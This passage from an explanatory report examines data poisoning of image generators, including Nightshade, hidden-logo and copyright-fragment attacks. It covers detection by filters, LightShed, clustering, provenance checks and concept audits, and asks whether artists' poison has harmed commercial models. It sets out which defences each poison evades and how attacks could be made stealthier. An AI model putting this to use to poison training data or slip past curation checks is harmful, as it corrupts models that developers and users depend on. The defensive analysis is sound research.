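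Some developers already have most of what they need for such a rule. Aubin and colleagues supply captions from four models for the pictures in MONET. HunyuanImage's developers use separate programs to identify named entities and read text in a picture, then compare the detected entities with the caption and keep only samples that pass. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), a study of image search, Llama 3.2 Vision scores Qwen2-VL's descriptions out of 10. If a description scores below 5, Qwen2-VL generates a new one, up to three times.

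A second captioning pass isn't always an independent check on the first. *SeFi-Image* (2026) refines each caption using both the image and information from the first pass, so an early mistake can influence the final text. The check is safer if the second model never receives the first caption and uses a different image encoder.

Captioning 3 billion pictures a second time is affordable. At GPIC's speed, it would take 45,000 GPU-hours, or $90,000 at $2 an hour, about a seventh of what Z-Image's developers report for their whole training process. The bigger drawback may be that a developer throws away good pictures, because two models' captions also differ for unpoisoned pictures, especially those of rare objects and unfamiliar characters. An attacker who knew both captioning models could also try to fool them together, which would be harder than fooling one.

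Agreement between captioners offers no protection against Nightshade, since two good captioners would both correctly describe its picture as a dog.

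## Whether scrapers and curators can find the poison

Developers can look for poison in each image-caption pair, across the whole dataset, in the records of where pictures came from, or in the trained model. Shan told Keegan in 2023 that his team had designed Nightshade so that good and bad data from artists' websites would be "very hard to separate". That was fair for the general-purpose filters his team tested, but it no longer holds for a detector trained on Nightshade's own output.

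### Filters that score one pair at a time

Shan and colleagues tested three filters on Nightshade, each at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean pairs.

A loss filter measures the model's ordinary training error on each image-caption pair and flags the pairs with the largest errors. A picture with the caption "dog" but the encoding of a cat should produce a large error, but so does an ordinary picture with a vague caption or an odd composition. The alignment filter uses CLIP scores, as LAION's did. A gradient filter calculates how each pair would change the model's weights and flags pairs whose changes look unusual. The last column of the table shows each result applied to an attack with 300 poison samples.

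| Signal | Dirty-label poison caught | Nightshade caught | Nightshade samples left out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | – | 47% | 159 |
| Poor alignment | 89% | 47% | 159 |
| Unusual gradient | – | Under 32% | More than 204 |

The 159 samples that pass the loss or alignment filter are still enough for the attack in the continued-training setting, where 100 made SDXL fail 85% of the time. An attacker who expects to lose half the poison can also post twice as much.

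The weak gradient result is a little surprising, since Nightshade's samples are thought to be strong because their effects on the weights are so similar. But a filter that looks for outliers scores each pair separately, so it might not detect that 300 unremarkable changes all push the weights in the same direction.

Combining the filters would help, but less so if they catch the same samples. If the three were independent, about 57 of the 300 samples would get past all of them, and the developer would lose 27% of the clean data. In practice they probably overlap, since a poorly matched caption also tends to produce a high loss.

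### Counting how often each concept appears

Curators can also watch for words that suddenly become more common. In an update of 100,000 pairs, a word found in 0.1% of captions should appear about 100 times, and chance would usually change that count by only about 10. Adding 100 poison samples would double the count, and a monitoring program would almost certainly detect the increase.

Shan and colleagues object that concept frequencies change with the news, fashions, and where the developer collects the data. A popular film about a dog could also double the count. The monitor is still useful as a first alarm in a small update, because someone can then look closely at the 200 pictures. They would easily notice cats captioned as dogs, but Nightshade pictures would look normal to them.

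A rise in a concept's image count is a much weaker signal when a model is trained from scratch. In the team's tests of such training, an attack needed poison images equal to about 2% of the pictures related to the concept, which would be 24,000 for a concept with 1.2 million. Ordinary changes in the mix of websites could easily raise the count by as much.

### What a 10% false-alarm rate means

A filter's usefulness also depends on how rare the poison is. If a dataset has $P$ poison samples and $C$ clean ones, and the filter catches a fraction $r$ of the poison and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the clean data, then the share of flagged samples that are really poison, called the precision, is

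$$\text{precision} = \frac{rP}{rP + fC}$$

If 300 of a million images are poison, a filter with 47% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags about 141 poison images and 100,000 clean ones. Only one in every 710 flagged images is poison (0.14% precision), too few for anyone to find the attack by looking through them.

Yet the Nightshade paper reports a precision of 73% for the loss filter. For the alignment filter, it reports 63% on Nightshade and 91% on dirty-label poison. Given the same recall and false-positive rates, this precision is possible only if the test data contained far more poison. Solving the formula for $P/C$ gives about 58 poison samples per 100 clean ones in the loss test, and 36 and 114 in the two alignment tests, compared with 0.03 in the million-image example. The precision figures therefore can't carry over to a large dataset, though the recall figures should do so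 reasonably well.

Low precision matters less to a developer who deletes whatever the filter flags. MONET's builders kept only one in 45 of LAION's English pictures, so losing another 10% may be acceptable. But the clean pairs that a loss filter removes are the unusual ones, which probably teach the model the most about rare subjects. The filter also misses more than half of the poison.

### How LightShed recognises Nightshade

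General filters check for side effects of poison. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a detector on the perturbation itself. The team, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, the University of Cambridge and the University of Texas at San Antonio, presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

The method depends on the artists' tools being available to anyone. Someone trying to defeat the protection runs ordinary pictures through Nightshade and compares each result with its original. This produces as many examples as they want, each with a known perturbation.

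A network called an autoencoder then learns to recover the perturbation from the protected picture alone. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a study from the University of California, Davis, explains how the parts work. The encoder learns to suppress what the picture shows, and the decoder draws an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat{\delta}$. To decide whether the picture is protected, the program computes the Shannon entropy of that estimate:

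$$H(\hat{\delta}) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the estimate's pixels that have value $i$. If the network finds nothing and draws a blank map, every pixel has the same value and the entropy is 0. If it draws a pattern with eight equally common values, the entropy is 3. The program flags any picture whose entropy exceeds a threshold and then subtracts the estimate:

$$x_{clean} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

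A network trained on enough of a tool's perturbations can learn their pattern, because they resemble one another and are more regular than the pictures they change.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. At that rate, one poison picture in 5,000 gets through, so artists would need about 500,000 in the screened data to get 100 past the detector.

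A perfect score on clean pictures is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how many the team tested. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean pictures, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. The 99.98% detection rate suggests the scale of the test, since a detector that missed just one poisoned picture would need to be tested on at least 4,000 to reach that rate. If the team also tested at least 4,000 clean pictures, the perfect score would rule out a false-alarm rate above roughly 0.075% at the same confidence level.

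| Clean pictures tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Clean pictures lost per million | Precision with 300 poison images per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 9% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 750 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 91% |

Even the worst of these rates, 0.3%, would be good enough for filtering, because developers already throw away far more images than that. The number of clean images tested matters more to anyone trying to accuse an artist of poisoning or estimate how common Nightshade is on the web. If one picture in 100,000 were poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 0.075% would produce 75 false alarms for every real detection.

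Running the detector probably takes little computing too, since an autoencoder needs only one pass through a network per picture, while Nightshade needs 500 optimisation steps. LightShed's developers release their code only on request and only for research, but a company with its own engineers could build a similar detector from the published method and the free Nightshade app. The company could also skip detection and clean every picture with ordinary image models like those Pleimling and colleagues tested, though that would take more computing.

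### Would a changed Nightshade escape?

Foerster and colleagues say that the method generalises across protection tools and that a single trained model can recognise poisoned pictures. The University of Cambridge describes the detection step more narrowly, as checking for "known poisoning techniques". The method could plausibly work to some extent on an unfamiliar tool, since many tools disturb similar encoders, but the near-perfect figures are for Nightshade.

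The Davis team's experiment gives some idea of what the detector responds to. They ran four versions of each of nine artworks through LightShed without retraining it: the original, one protected with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze. Inside the network, the pictures grouped mainly by subject, so a protected castle stayed close to the original castle, but within each group the protected versions were separate from the clean one. The middle layers reacted strongly to protection, and the same few channels (individual feature detectors in the network) reacted across pictures and styles.

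Nine artworks are too few to measure a detection rate, but that consistency supports the idea that the fingerprint comes from the tool rather than the picture. The Chicago team advises artists to run Nightshade first and then Glaze, but in this experiment using both made the detectable structure stronger. The network responded to the combined pictures much as it did to pictures protected with Glaze alone.

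The Davis researchers suggest that future tools use perturbations that are more random, less evenly spread and better matched to the picture's own frequencies. A poison can only be so random, because its many small changes have to push the encoding in one direction. But the changes can have a coordinated effect on an image encoder without forming a regular pattern that a detector could pick up, so a stealthier Nightshade may well be possible.

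A new version of the poison might not stay hidden for long. Once artists can get it, so can anyone who wants to train a detector, and a developer only has to generate fresh examples and train again. The University of Chicago team's update to Glaze 2.1 only had to resist a fixed cleaning method, whereas a detector like LightShed can be retrained on each new version. Pictures already online would still carry the old perturbation.

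The tool's developers could keep an algorithm secret by running it on their own servers. Artists would then have to upload their unprotected work, and anyone with an account could still collect before-and-after pairs of images. Artists can also lower Nightshade's intensity, which might make the pattern harder to recognise but would weaken the poison.

LightShed therefore seems most effective against the people Nightshade was built for. A vandal or a rival company can write a private version that uses a different encoder and never publish an example. A detector trained on the public app might miss the images it poisons.

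LightShed also weakens the Nightshade team's argument that filtering honours the artists' wish to stay out of the data, because subtracting the poison gives the company a picture it can use. LightShed's developers present the work as a call for better protection. "We see this as a chance to co-evolve defenses," said Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the Darmstadt researchers.

### Logos show up only in a group of pictures

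A picture poisoned with a visible logo contains no perturbation for a detector to find. People and GPT-4o also mostly missed the KAIST team's logos when they judged pictures one at a time. An alignment filter doesn't help either, because an attacker can start with pictures that have high CLIP scores, as *Silent Branding Attack* points out.

The logo becomes suspicious only when it recurs across images. The KAIST researchers gave GPT-4o several pictures at once, asked about the set, and found that it could identify the repeated pattern. Once GPT-4o had detected the logo in one picture, it consistently detected it in later ones. The researchers give no detection rate or price, but they say the long inputs make GPT-4o computationally demanding, and they leave a more efficient method to future work.

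The question has to be about the pictures as a group. People in the team's study saw the same logo 25 times, but they judged each picture separately, and the repetition didn't lead them to object.

The logo is harder to find when it is rarer, because repetition is visible only if at least two pictures in a group contain the logo. The table gives the chance that a random group of 20 pictures contains at least two with the logo.

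| Share of pictures with the logo | Chance that a group has at least two | Average number of groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98% | 1 |
| 5% | 26% | 4 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 5,300 |

Someone who downloads a collection for fine-tuning could check it in an afternoon. The attack without trigger words needs a large share of branded pictures, so the first or second group of pictures viewed would probably expose it. The version with a trigger phrase is harder to find in random groups, but grouping pictures with similar captions makes it easier. If only 0.1% of the pictures were poisoned, the checker would have to look through more than 100,000 on average, though at that rate the logo might not appear in the model's output.

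A curator with $N$ pictures would need at least about $N^2/400$ groups of 20 to compare every picture with every other. For the 46.3 million LAION pictures in MONET, that is more than 5 trillion groups, so the curator of a large dataset first needs some way to group likely matches.

Curators could look for a hidden logo with the tools the KAIST team used to check whether generated pictures contained it. The team used OWLv2, a network that finds objects from a written description, to locate anything resembling a "logo". They then used DINOv2, a network that turns pictures into vectors, to compare each find with the known logo. A curator who doesn't know the logo could compare the finds with one another instead. A tight cluster of unfamiliar symbols from unrelated pictures would be worth inspecting. Famous brands would form much bigger clusters, and the detector would miss some small or stylised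 marks, but computers can quickly search tens of millions of vectors for close neighbours.

### Pieces of a copyrighted picture

SilentBadDiffusion passes copy detection for a similar reason. It spreads a protected picture over many poison images, so no single image looks enough like the target to trigger a match.

However, each part appears in many pictures, roughly 24 in the tests with 118 poison pictures and about five parts per target. Since the attacker copies each part from the original, it should look much the same every time. A program that matches small regions instead of whole images might find the same pair of finned ears in many otherwise unrelated pictures.

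A curator who knows which work to protect could cut it into parts and search for each one. That would take about five searches per work, which is feasible for a studio's main characters but not for every copyrighted picture on the web. The searches would also return many innocent pictures, because emojis, stock illustrations and product photographs appear in so many images online.

Li and colleagues built TraceGuard to find patterns across a whole dataset. It might work better against this attack than against logos, because the same phrase accompanies the same part. Re-captioning could make that pattern harder to detect by varying the wording.

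Filters that remove AI-generated pictures, like the one MOSS-Image's developers use, might also catch SilentBadDiffusion's pictures by accident, because the attack uses image models to paint its scenes. Nobody seems to have tested this. Such a filter would be less likely to catch the KAIST pictures, where the image model repaints only a small area.

### Grouping pictures by what the generator sees

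Clustering could in principle find Nightshade too, if the curator uses the generator's own image encoder. For example, the curator could encode every picture captioned "dog" and cluster the results. The encodings of ordinary dog pictures should vary widely, while those of Nightshade's samples should lie fairly close to one another and close to those of pictures of one wrong thing. CLIP would be a poor choice of encoder, because the perturbation barely changes its output.

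Some caution is warranted because Ding and colleagues couldn't separate clean from poisoned samples by how badly each fitted the rest of the data. A VAE's output also records colours and positions in detail, so the outputs for two photographs of the same breed can be far apart.

It may be easier to encode each picture, decode it and look for a change, as Lu and colleagues did to find hidden works. A picture of a dog that Nightshade has altered so that its encoding resembles a cat's should also come back changed. This test doesn't require knowledge of the poisoning tool, so it could catch private versions that LightShed misses. But in one of Lu and colleagues' tests, a threshold strict enough to catch every hidden work also flagged 42 of 100 ordinary photographs. The false-alarm rate would have to be much lower before anyone could use the test on a large dataset.

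### Checking where and when pictures appeared

A curator can also judge images by their source instead of their pixels. A hundred dog pictures from a two-week-old site are more suspicious than a hundred from sites with long histories. Limiting how many pictures each domain can contribute would force an attacker to use more domains. With a limit of 100, an attack that needs 24,000 images would require at least 240.

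These checks work particularly well against the expired-domain attack. A trainer can skip pictures from any domain that changed hands after the curator compiled the list of links, even without a hash to check them against. Someone who downloads a copy of a popular fine-tuning collection can compare it with the original, which should reveal any added logos.

They work much less well against artists. Glaze and Nightshade have together been downloaded about 8.8 million times, according to LightShed's developers. Artists who use these tools may each post only a few pictures, on accounts they have held for years, so their accounts look like any other artist's. Blocking the sites they use would remove the art along with the poison, and the artists might be satisfied with that.

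A cruder solution is to train only on pictures collected before January 2024, when the public could first download Nightshade. Those pictures should contain almost none of its output, but the developer would give up everything that has appeared since, including new products, characters and styles. Older collections could also still contain dirty-label poison or images from private attacks.

Dataset builders' documented practices only partly overlap with these ideas. Public Domain 12M waits two weeks for moderators, which is a real delay-based check. Other pipelines use site blocklists, watermark detectors and logo detectors mainly to improve picture quality and limit legal risk, and their effect on poison is a side benefit. A large company could be running a filter like LightShed without telling anyone, since publishing the details would help attackers avoid it.

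### Testing the trained model one concept at a time

Poison that passes every check on the data does harm only if it changes the model's pictures. A developer can therefore train a small trial model, or run the planned update, and test the resulting model word by word before release.

Generating ten pictures for each of the 22,833 English words in LAION-Aesthetic's captions would take about 127 GPU-hours at two seconds per picture and cost roughly $500 at $4 an hour. A CLIP classifier could then check whether each picture matches its prompt.

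Suppose the developer generates ten pictures for each word and investigates any word for which at least five fail. In Shan and colleagues' tests, clean models failed less than 8% of the time, and SDXL failed 85% of the time on a concept with 100 poison samples. If each picture fails independently at those rates, the developer would miss about one poisoned word in 700 and get around 13 false alarms across the vocabulary. A weaker attack that spoils half of the pictures would go undetected 38% of the time, so a careful developer would generate more than ten pictures per word.

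The real false-alarm count would be higher, because the 8% figure comes from common objects and well-known styles, and many of the 22,833 words are abstract or obscure. A developer who is continuing to train an existing model can avoid this problem by testing the model before and after the update and looking only at words whose images got worse.

Bleed-through makes the audit easier, because poisoning one concept in SDXL also damaged about 18 close neighbours. A developer who tested a random tenth of the vocabulary would have about an 86% chance of including at least one badly affected word. The audit's main gap is names and multi-word phrases. There are too many artists and characters to test them all, and they also take the least poison to corrupt.

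A trial run also has to be large enough for the poison to show. Under the 2% rule, a random sample keeps the same ratio of poison to related clean pictures, so an attack with 24,000 images in a dataset of 600 million would put about 40 in a sample of a million, close to the number that worked in the from-scratch tests. Training on a million pairs took Shan and colleagues eight days on one A100, which would cost about $770 at the same rate. But if 50 poison samples target an illustrator whose name is very rare in a dataset of 600 million, the trial sample will probably contain none of them.

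### Tracing a bad picture back to its source

Once an audit has found a damaged word, the poison is much easier to find because the developer can ignore everything unrelated to that word. For example, an update of 100,000 pairs might contain 200 clean pictures related to dogs and 300 poison samples. Among those 500 pairs, the loss filter would flag 141 poison samples and 20 clean ones, a precision of 88%. The same filter had a precision of 0.14% in the million-image example.

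There would still be 159 poison samples left. In continued training, the simplest remedy is to delete all 500 dog pictures and rerun the update from the old checkpoint, which can already draw dogs. A developer training from scratch needs those pictures and would have to sort them more carefully.

Influence methods can help with that sorting. They estimate how much each training sample contributed to a particular result. A common version compares gradients at several checkpoints saved during training:

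$$I(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(z; \theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z'; \theta_k)$$

Here $z$ is a training pair, $z'$ is the bad output with its prompt, $\theta_k$ is the model's weights at checkpoint $k$, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The product is large and positive when learning from $z$ makes the model more likely to produce $z'$. The product uses the shared direction, which an outlier filter does not use. If the word "dog" produces a cat, the pairs that push the model towards drawing cats for "dog" should rank highest.

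Computing gradients for hundreds of millions of pictures would take a lot of computation, but limiting the search to one concept greatly reduces the work. At one second per picture, 1.2 million related pictures would take about 330 GPU-hours for each checkpoint. The accuracy of the search is less certain. Guo and colleagues traced copies made by SilentBadDiffusion back to the training data and found around 60% of the poison, but the fine-tuning sets were small.

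The audit works better against some attacks than others. A developer can find a logo by generating pictures from ordinary prompts and looking for recurring marks, if the logo is common enough. SilentBadDiffusion copies its target only when a prompt lists the right parts, and only the attacker knows that list, so a word-by-word test would almost certainly miss this attack.

The table brings the checks together. Percentages are measured detection rates, and the other entries are predictions from how the attacks work.

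| Poison | Alignment filter | Perturbation detector | Comparing many pictures | Source and date checks | Concept audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 89% | Nothing to find | Likely to find it | Useful if it comes from few sites | Likely to find the damaged word |
| Nightshade | 47% | 99.98% for the public tool | Possible with the generator's own encoder | Weak, because many artists use it | Likely to find the damaged word |
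| Picture that fools the captioner | All of the basic attack, 6% of the adaptive one | Possible with suitable examples | Possible | Useful if it comes from few sites | Likely to find the damaged word |
| Blended logo | Very unlikely to find it | Nothing to find | GPT-4o found it, but no rate is available | Strong if an original copy exists | Only with a search for recurring marks |
| Copyrighted picture in pieces | Unlikely to find it | Nothing to find | Possible by matching repeated parts | Useful if it comes from few sites | Very unlikely without the attacker's prompt |

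## Whether artists' poison has harmed any commercial model

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of Nightshade or a similar tool damaging a commercial image generator. Either too little working poison has reached these models to harm them, or nobody outside the companies has noticed the harm.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a developer's admission. Without one, an outsider could compare two versions of a model. Suppose the Nightshade app disguises cars as cows. If the old version drew cars correctly and the new one gave some of them legs and a tail, poison would be the most likely cause. If the new version just drew cars less well, that would be weak evidence of poisoning.

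This test would take fairly little work. An investigator could treat a few pictures with the app, pass them through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder to look for traces of the disguise, and then generate 1,000 cars with each version of the commercial model. If none looked like a cow, the true rate of cow-like images would probably be below 0.3%. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

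Finding poison in a training set would show that a model trained on it had been exposed, but not that the poison had harmed the model. Outsiders can't inspect the commercial training sets that matter most. They could scan the open GPIC dataset, and a LightShed-style detector that handled 100 pictures a second could check all 100 million of its pictures for about $1,100. But GPIC contains only openly licensed pictures, and artists who object to AI training probably contributed few of them.

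Counting captions wouldn't be enough either. In a test Shan describes, the Chicago team repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples, so a sudden increase in captions about cars could easily be chance.

The OECD monitor lists Nightshade as a hazard and notes no direct harm. The entry dates from December 2023, a month before the app came out, so it does not cover what happened afterwards.

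### How many people have the tool

The team released Nightshade on 18 January 2024. Ben Zhao, who leads the team, told VentureBeat that people had downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The table gives later download totals from Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) and from LightShed's developers.

| Date | Nightshade | Glaze | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 250,000 | 2.2 million | – |
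| March 2025 | More than 2 million | More than 5 million | – |
| Mid-2025 | – | – | More than 8.8 million |

University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* puts Glaze downloads at almost seven million, most of the 8.8 million total. Glaze isn't designed to corrupt a base model, so the relevant figure is Nightshade's, about two million.

Even that figure doesn't show how many people use the app. Someone who installs it on two computers, or downloads it again after an update, probably counts twice. Zhao told Scientific American that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded Nightshade and begun using it. But the team doesn't seem to have published a count of treated pictures, and there is no public estimate of how many are online or in public datasets. Plagiarism Today's *Poisoning the AI Well* points out that most artists and photographers do nothing to protect their pictures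 before uploading them, and that Nightshade's slow processing may discourage others.

### From a download to a training set

A treated picture affects a model only if the artist posts it, the perturbation survives, a crawler collects the picture, and the trainer's filters keep it.

Websites often resize and compress uploads. In its user guide, the University of Chicago team tells artists to do any resizing before they run Nightshade for the strongest effect, which suggests that later resizing weakens the poison. Whoever trains a model on the picture may then shrink it again. Reducing an illustration from 2,048 pixels wide to 512 averages each block of 16 pixels into one, which could remove much of a fine pattern. Compression probably weakens the poison less, since the team says artists can convert the finished file to JPG.

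A rough calculation shows how quickly the numbers could shrink. Its assumptions are guesses, except for the filter rate, which MONET's builders reported for LAION's English pictures.

| Step | Assumption | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Artists post treated pictures | One in five of 2 million downloads leads to ten pictures | 4 million |
| The perturbation survives resizing | Half | 2 million |
| A crawler collects the picture | One in ten | 200,000 |
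| The picture passes the filters | One in 45 | 4,400 |
| The picture shows one particular popular subject | One in 100 | 44 |

By the 2% rule, corrupting a concept that makes up 0.2% of a 600-million-image dataset, or 1.2 million images, takes about 24,000 poison images. Even if artists posted five times as many pictures and crawlers collected five times as large a share of them, only about 1,100 poison images would reach the model.

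A subject that is popular with artists but rare in captions would be easier to corrupt. Fantasy artists paint many dragons, for example, but the word "dragon" appears in only 0.049% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions. Applied only to captions with that word, the rule gives about 5,900 images.

The better-known figure of 100 images assumes that all the poison reaches the model in one small update. If 1,100 poison images were spread evenly through 600 million, fewer than one in five updates of 100,000 randomly chosen images would contain any. Artists would have a better chance of harming a model that its developer updates mainly on newly posted art, where poison images should be more common.

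Some training sets are also older than Nightshade. LAION released LAION-5B in 2022, so its curators can't have collected any pictures treated with the app. An artist could still add a treated picture by replacing the file at an address that LAION lists, since trainers download the pictures from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues showed that someone who buys an expired domain can make the same kind of swap, but an artist who already controls the page wouldn't need to buy one. Trainers who check file hashes would reject the new file.

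### Whether artists' poison adds up

According to The Phoblographer, the Nightshade app suggests a tag for a picture's subject only when the user selects a single picture, so an artist who processes a whole portfolio at once gets no suggestions. Under the method in the Nightshade paper, a picture with the wrong tag would contribute to an attack on the wrong word.

The guide has no step for choosing the destination concept. The app presumably chooses it by a fixed rule, because the attack is strongest when all pictures of a concept are disguised as the same thing. But the guide doesn't specify whether every copy of the app uses the same rule. Published examples don't settle this, since Scientific American describes cats turning into dogs and Chicago magazine describes them turning into chairs. Anyone with two computers could check by treating the same picture on both and comparing the encodings.

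If 1,000 pictures of cars all push the model towards cows, their effects add up. If the app splits them evenly among ten unrelated destinations, the combined push is only about a third as strong, equal to that of $100\sqrt{10} \approx 316$ pictures with a single destination. The real loss would be smaller, since all 1,000 pictures would still push the model away from ordinary cars.

Tags could also divide the artists' efforts. The guide recommends tagging a picture of Supergirl as "supergirl", not "girl". Poison for a specific word has fewer clean pictures to outweigh, but fewer artists will use that word. Bleed-through would let poison for "supergirl" also affect "girl", though it could partly cancel the poison for "girl" if the two pushed the model toward different concepts.

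Attacks on unrelated subjects don't seem to interfere with each other. In one of the Chicago team's tests, 100 samples linked "dog" to cats and another 100 linked "fantasy art" to impressionism. When asked for a dog in a fantasy art style, the model produced a cat in something like an impressionist style. So an artist who poisons pictures of dogs doesn't undo the work of one who poisons a style, but neither artist's samples help corrupt the other's concept faster.

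The guide also recommends putting the tag in the alt text, in the caption or near the picture. Many artists probably forget to, but a developer's captioning model may supply the tag when it describes what the picture visibly shows.

### What the companies and the Nightshade team have said

According to Shan's dissertation, the team told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publishing it. None of these companies seems to have said publicly that it found Nightshade pictures in its data or had to repair a model because of them. In January 2024, Zhao told VentureBeat that his team hadn't heard from developers and didn't expect to.

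*MIT Technology Review* later asked the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for comment, and 80 Level reports that only OpenAI replied. The company's spokesperson mentioned work on robustness but didn't say whether anyone had found poison. 80 Level acknowledges that only the developers could say for certain.

The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, because a company with a damaged model would have good reason to hide the damage from customers and other potential attackers, and a company whose model was undamaged would have little reason to say so.

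The Nightshade team's silence is more informative because the team would benefit from publicising a real case. Shan submitted his dissertation in August 2025, 19 months after the app's release. In its Nightshade chapter, he describes the strong response from artists but reports no damage to a commercial model. However, the chapter closely follows the 2024 paper, so he may not have updated it. Zhao may also have no way to know of any damage, since his team can't inspect the companies' training data.

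### Tests by outside researchers

Two teams outside Chicago have trained open models on Nightshade samples and confirmed that the attack can work. Lee and colleagues ran one of these tests, and *Awakening the Hydra* describes the other. They show that the Chicago results weren't peculiar to one laboratory, but both teams put the poison directly into the training data, which leaves out most of what happens to a picture that an artist posts online. No one seems to have published a more realistic test, which would collect treated art from the sites where artists posted it, pass it through an ordinary filtering and captioning pipeline, and use it to update a current model.

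Commercial models have also improved visibly since Nightshade's release. In March 2025, 14 months later, OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT image mode whose imitations of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, were good enough to go viral. This is good evidence that the model hadn't broken down overall, but weak evidence about individual words or lesser-known artists, because the web is full of untreated Ghibli pictures.

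### Why no damage is visible

The main reason is probably that artists have poisoned too few images. The calculation above depends on guesses, but even fairly generous guesses give too few poisoned images to corrupt a common word in a large training run. Outsiders could check this by running a poison detector on a recent crawl of popular art sites.

The poison may also work poorly on current models. As of May 2026, the newest version on the University of Chicago download page was 1.0.2, an April 2024 bug fix for Macs. Artists who use the app today are therefore probably computing poison against models from 2024 or earlier, while many newer generators have different encoders. Researchers could test this on open models such as FLUX by encoding treated pictures and checking whether the encodings move towards the destination concept.

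Re-captioning could explain why nobody has seen damage from false captions, since it replaces them. It is a poor explanation for Nightshade's lack of visible effect, because it leaves the perturbation in the image.

Filtering may explain some of the lack of damage, particularly after August 2025, when Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed. It would explain the lack of damage in 2024 only if companies had already built better filters than the general ones in the Chicago tests. A company could have done so privately, and outsiders couldn't tell.

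A company that trained on licensed, synthetic or older data would also avoid most of the poison. If its model can draw a character that first appeared in 2025, some of the training data must be newer than Nightshade. But the company could have licensed those newer pictures, so the model's ability to draw the character doesn't prove that the company scraped them.

A developer might also find damage before release and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Outsiders would see an ordinary delay or notice nothing. Evidence could still come out in court, as Stability's internal chat about watermarks did in the Getty case.

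Finally, the damage may be limited to names that few people use in prompts. An illustrator could check for it by prompting a model for their own style, but a poor imitation might only mean that the model was trained on too few of their pictures. It would be more suspicious if the images consistently resembled the style or object the app had used as a disguise.

We would expect no visible damage under any of these explanations, so its absence doesn't show which are correct. Too little poison and poor transfer would together be enough to explain it, without any secret filters or abandoned training runs.

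### Effects other than damage

Poison could influence developers even if it never harms a model. In AIPressRoom's copy of an October 2023 article, the illustrator Eva Toorenent said she expected Nightshade to make AI companies "think twice" about taking artists' work. The Nightshade team hoped that companies would respect opt-outs or pay for licences.

There is little sign that poison has caused either change. Foley reports in *Game-changing new tool could "poison" AI image generators* that the team expected companies that already respected opt-outs to see "minimal or zero impact". If companies have become more careful about scraping, lawsuits and new regulations could explain it equally well. It would be more convincing if crawlers avoided sites where many artists use Nightshade but still collected from similar sites where few do.

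Zhao told Scientific American only that poison could "theoretically" encourage companies to pay for licences. Shan reports discussions with several companies in creative industries that wanted to use Nightshade on their own pictures. This shows interest from copyright owners, but not that any AI developer bought a licence because of poison.

After the Ghibli images spread, OpenAI blocked certain requests for the styles of living artists. LightShed's developers describe this as part of a wider debate about copyright. These safeguards act on users' prompts and wouldn't stop poison from entering the training data, so there is no reason to attribute them to Nightshade.

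Any effect on filtering costs is also hard to detect. OpenAI's comment suggests that the company does some work on robustness, but OpenAI didn't say how much it spends or name Nightshade as the reason. Developers already pay for filters that remove duplicate, watermarked and poor-quality pictures, so the cost of one more detector probably wouldn't be noticeable.

The publishers of six public datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them about expired domains. This is the clearest change that can be traced to image poisoning, but the publishers were responding to researchers who had demonstrated a weakness, not to artists or to a damaged model.
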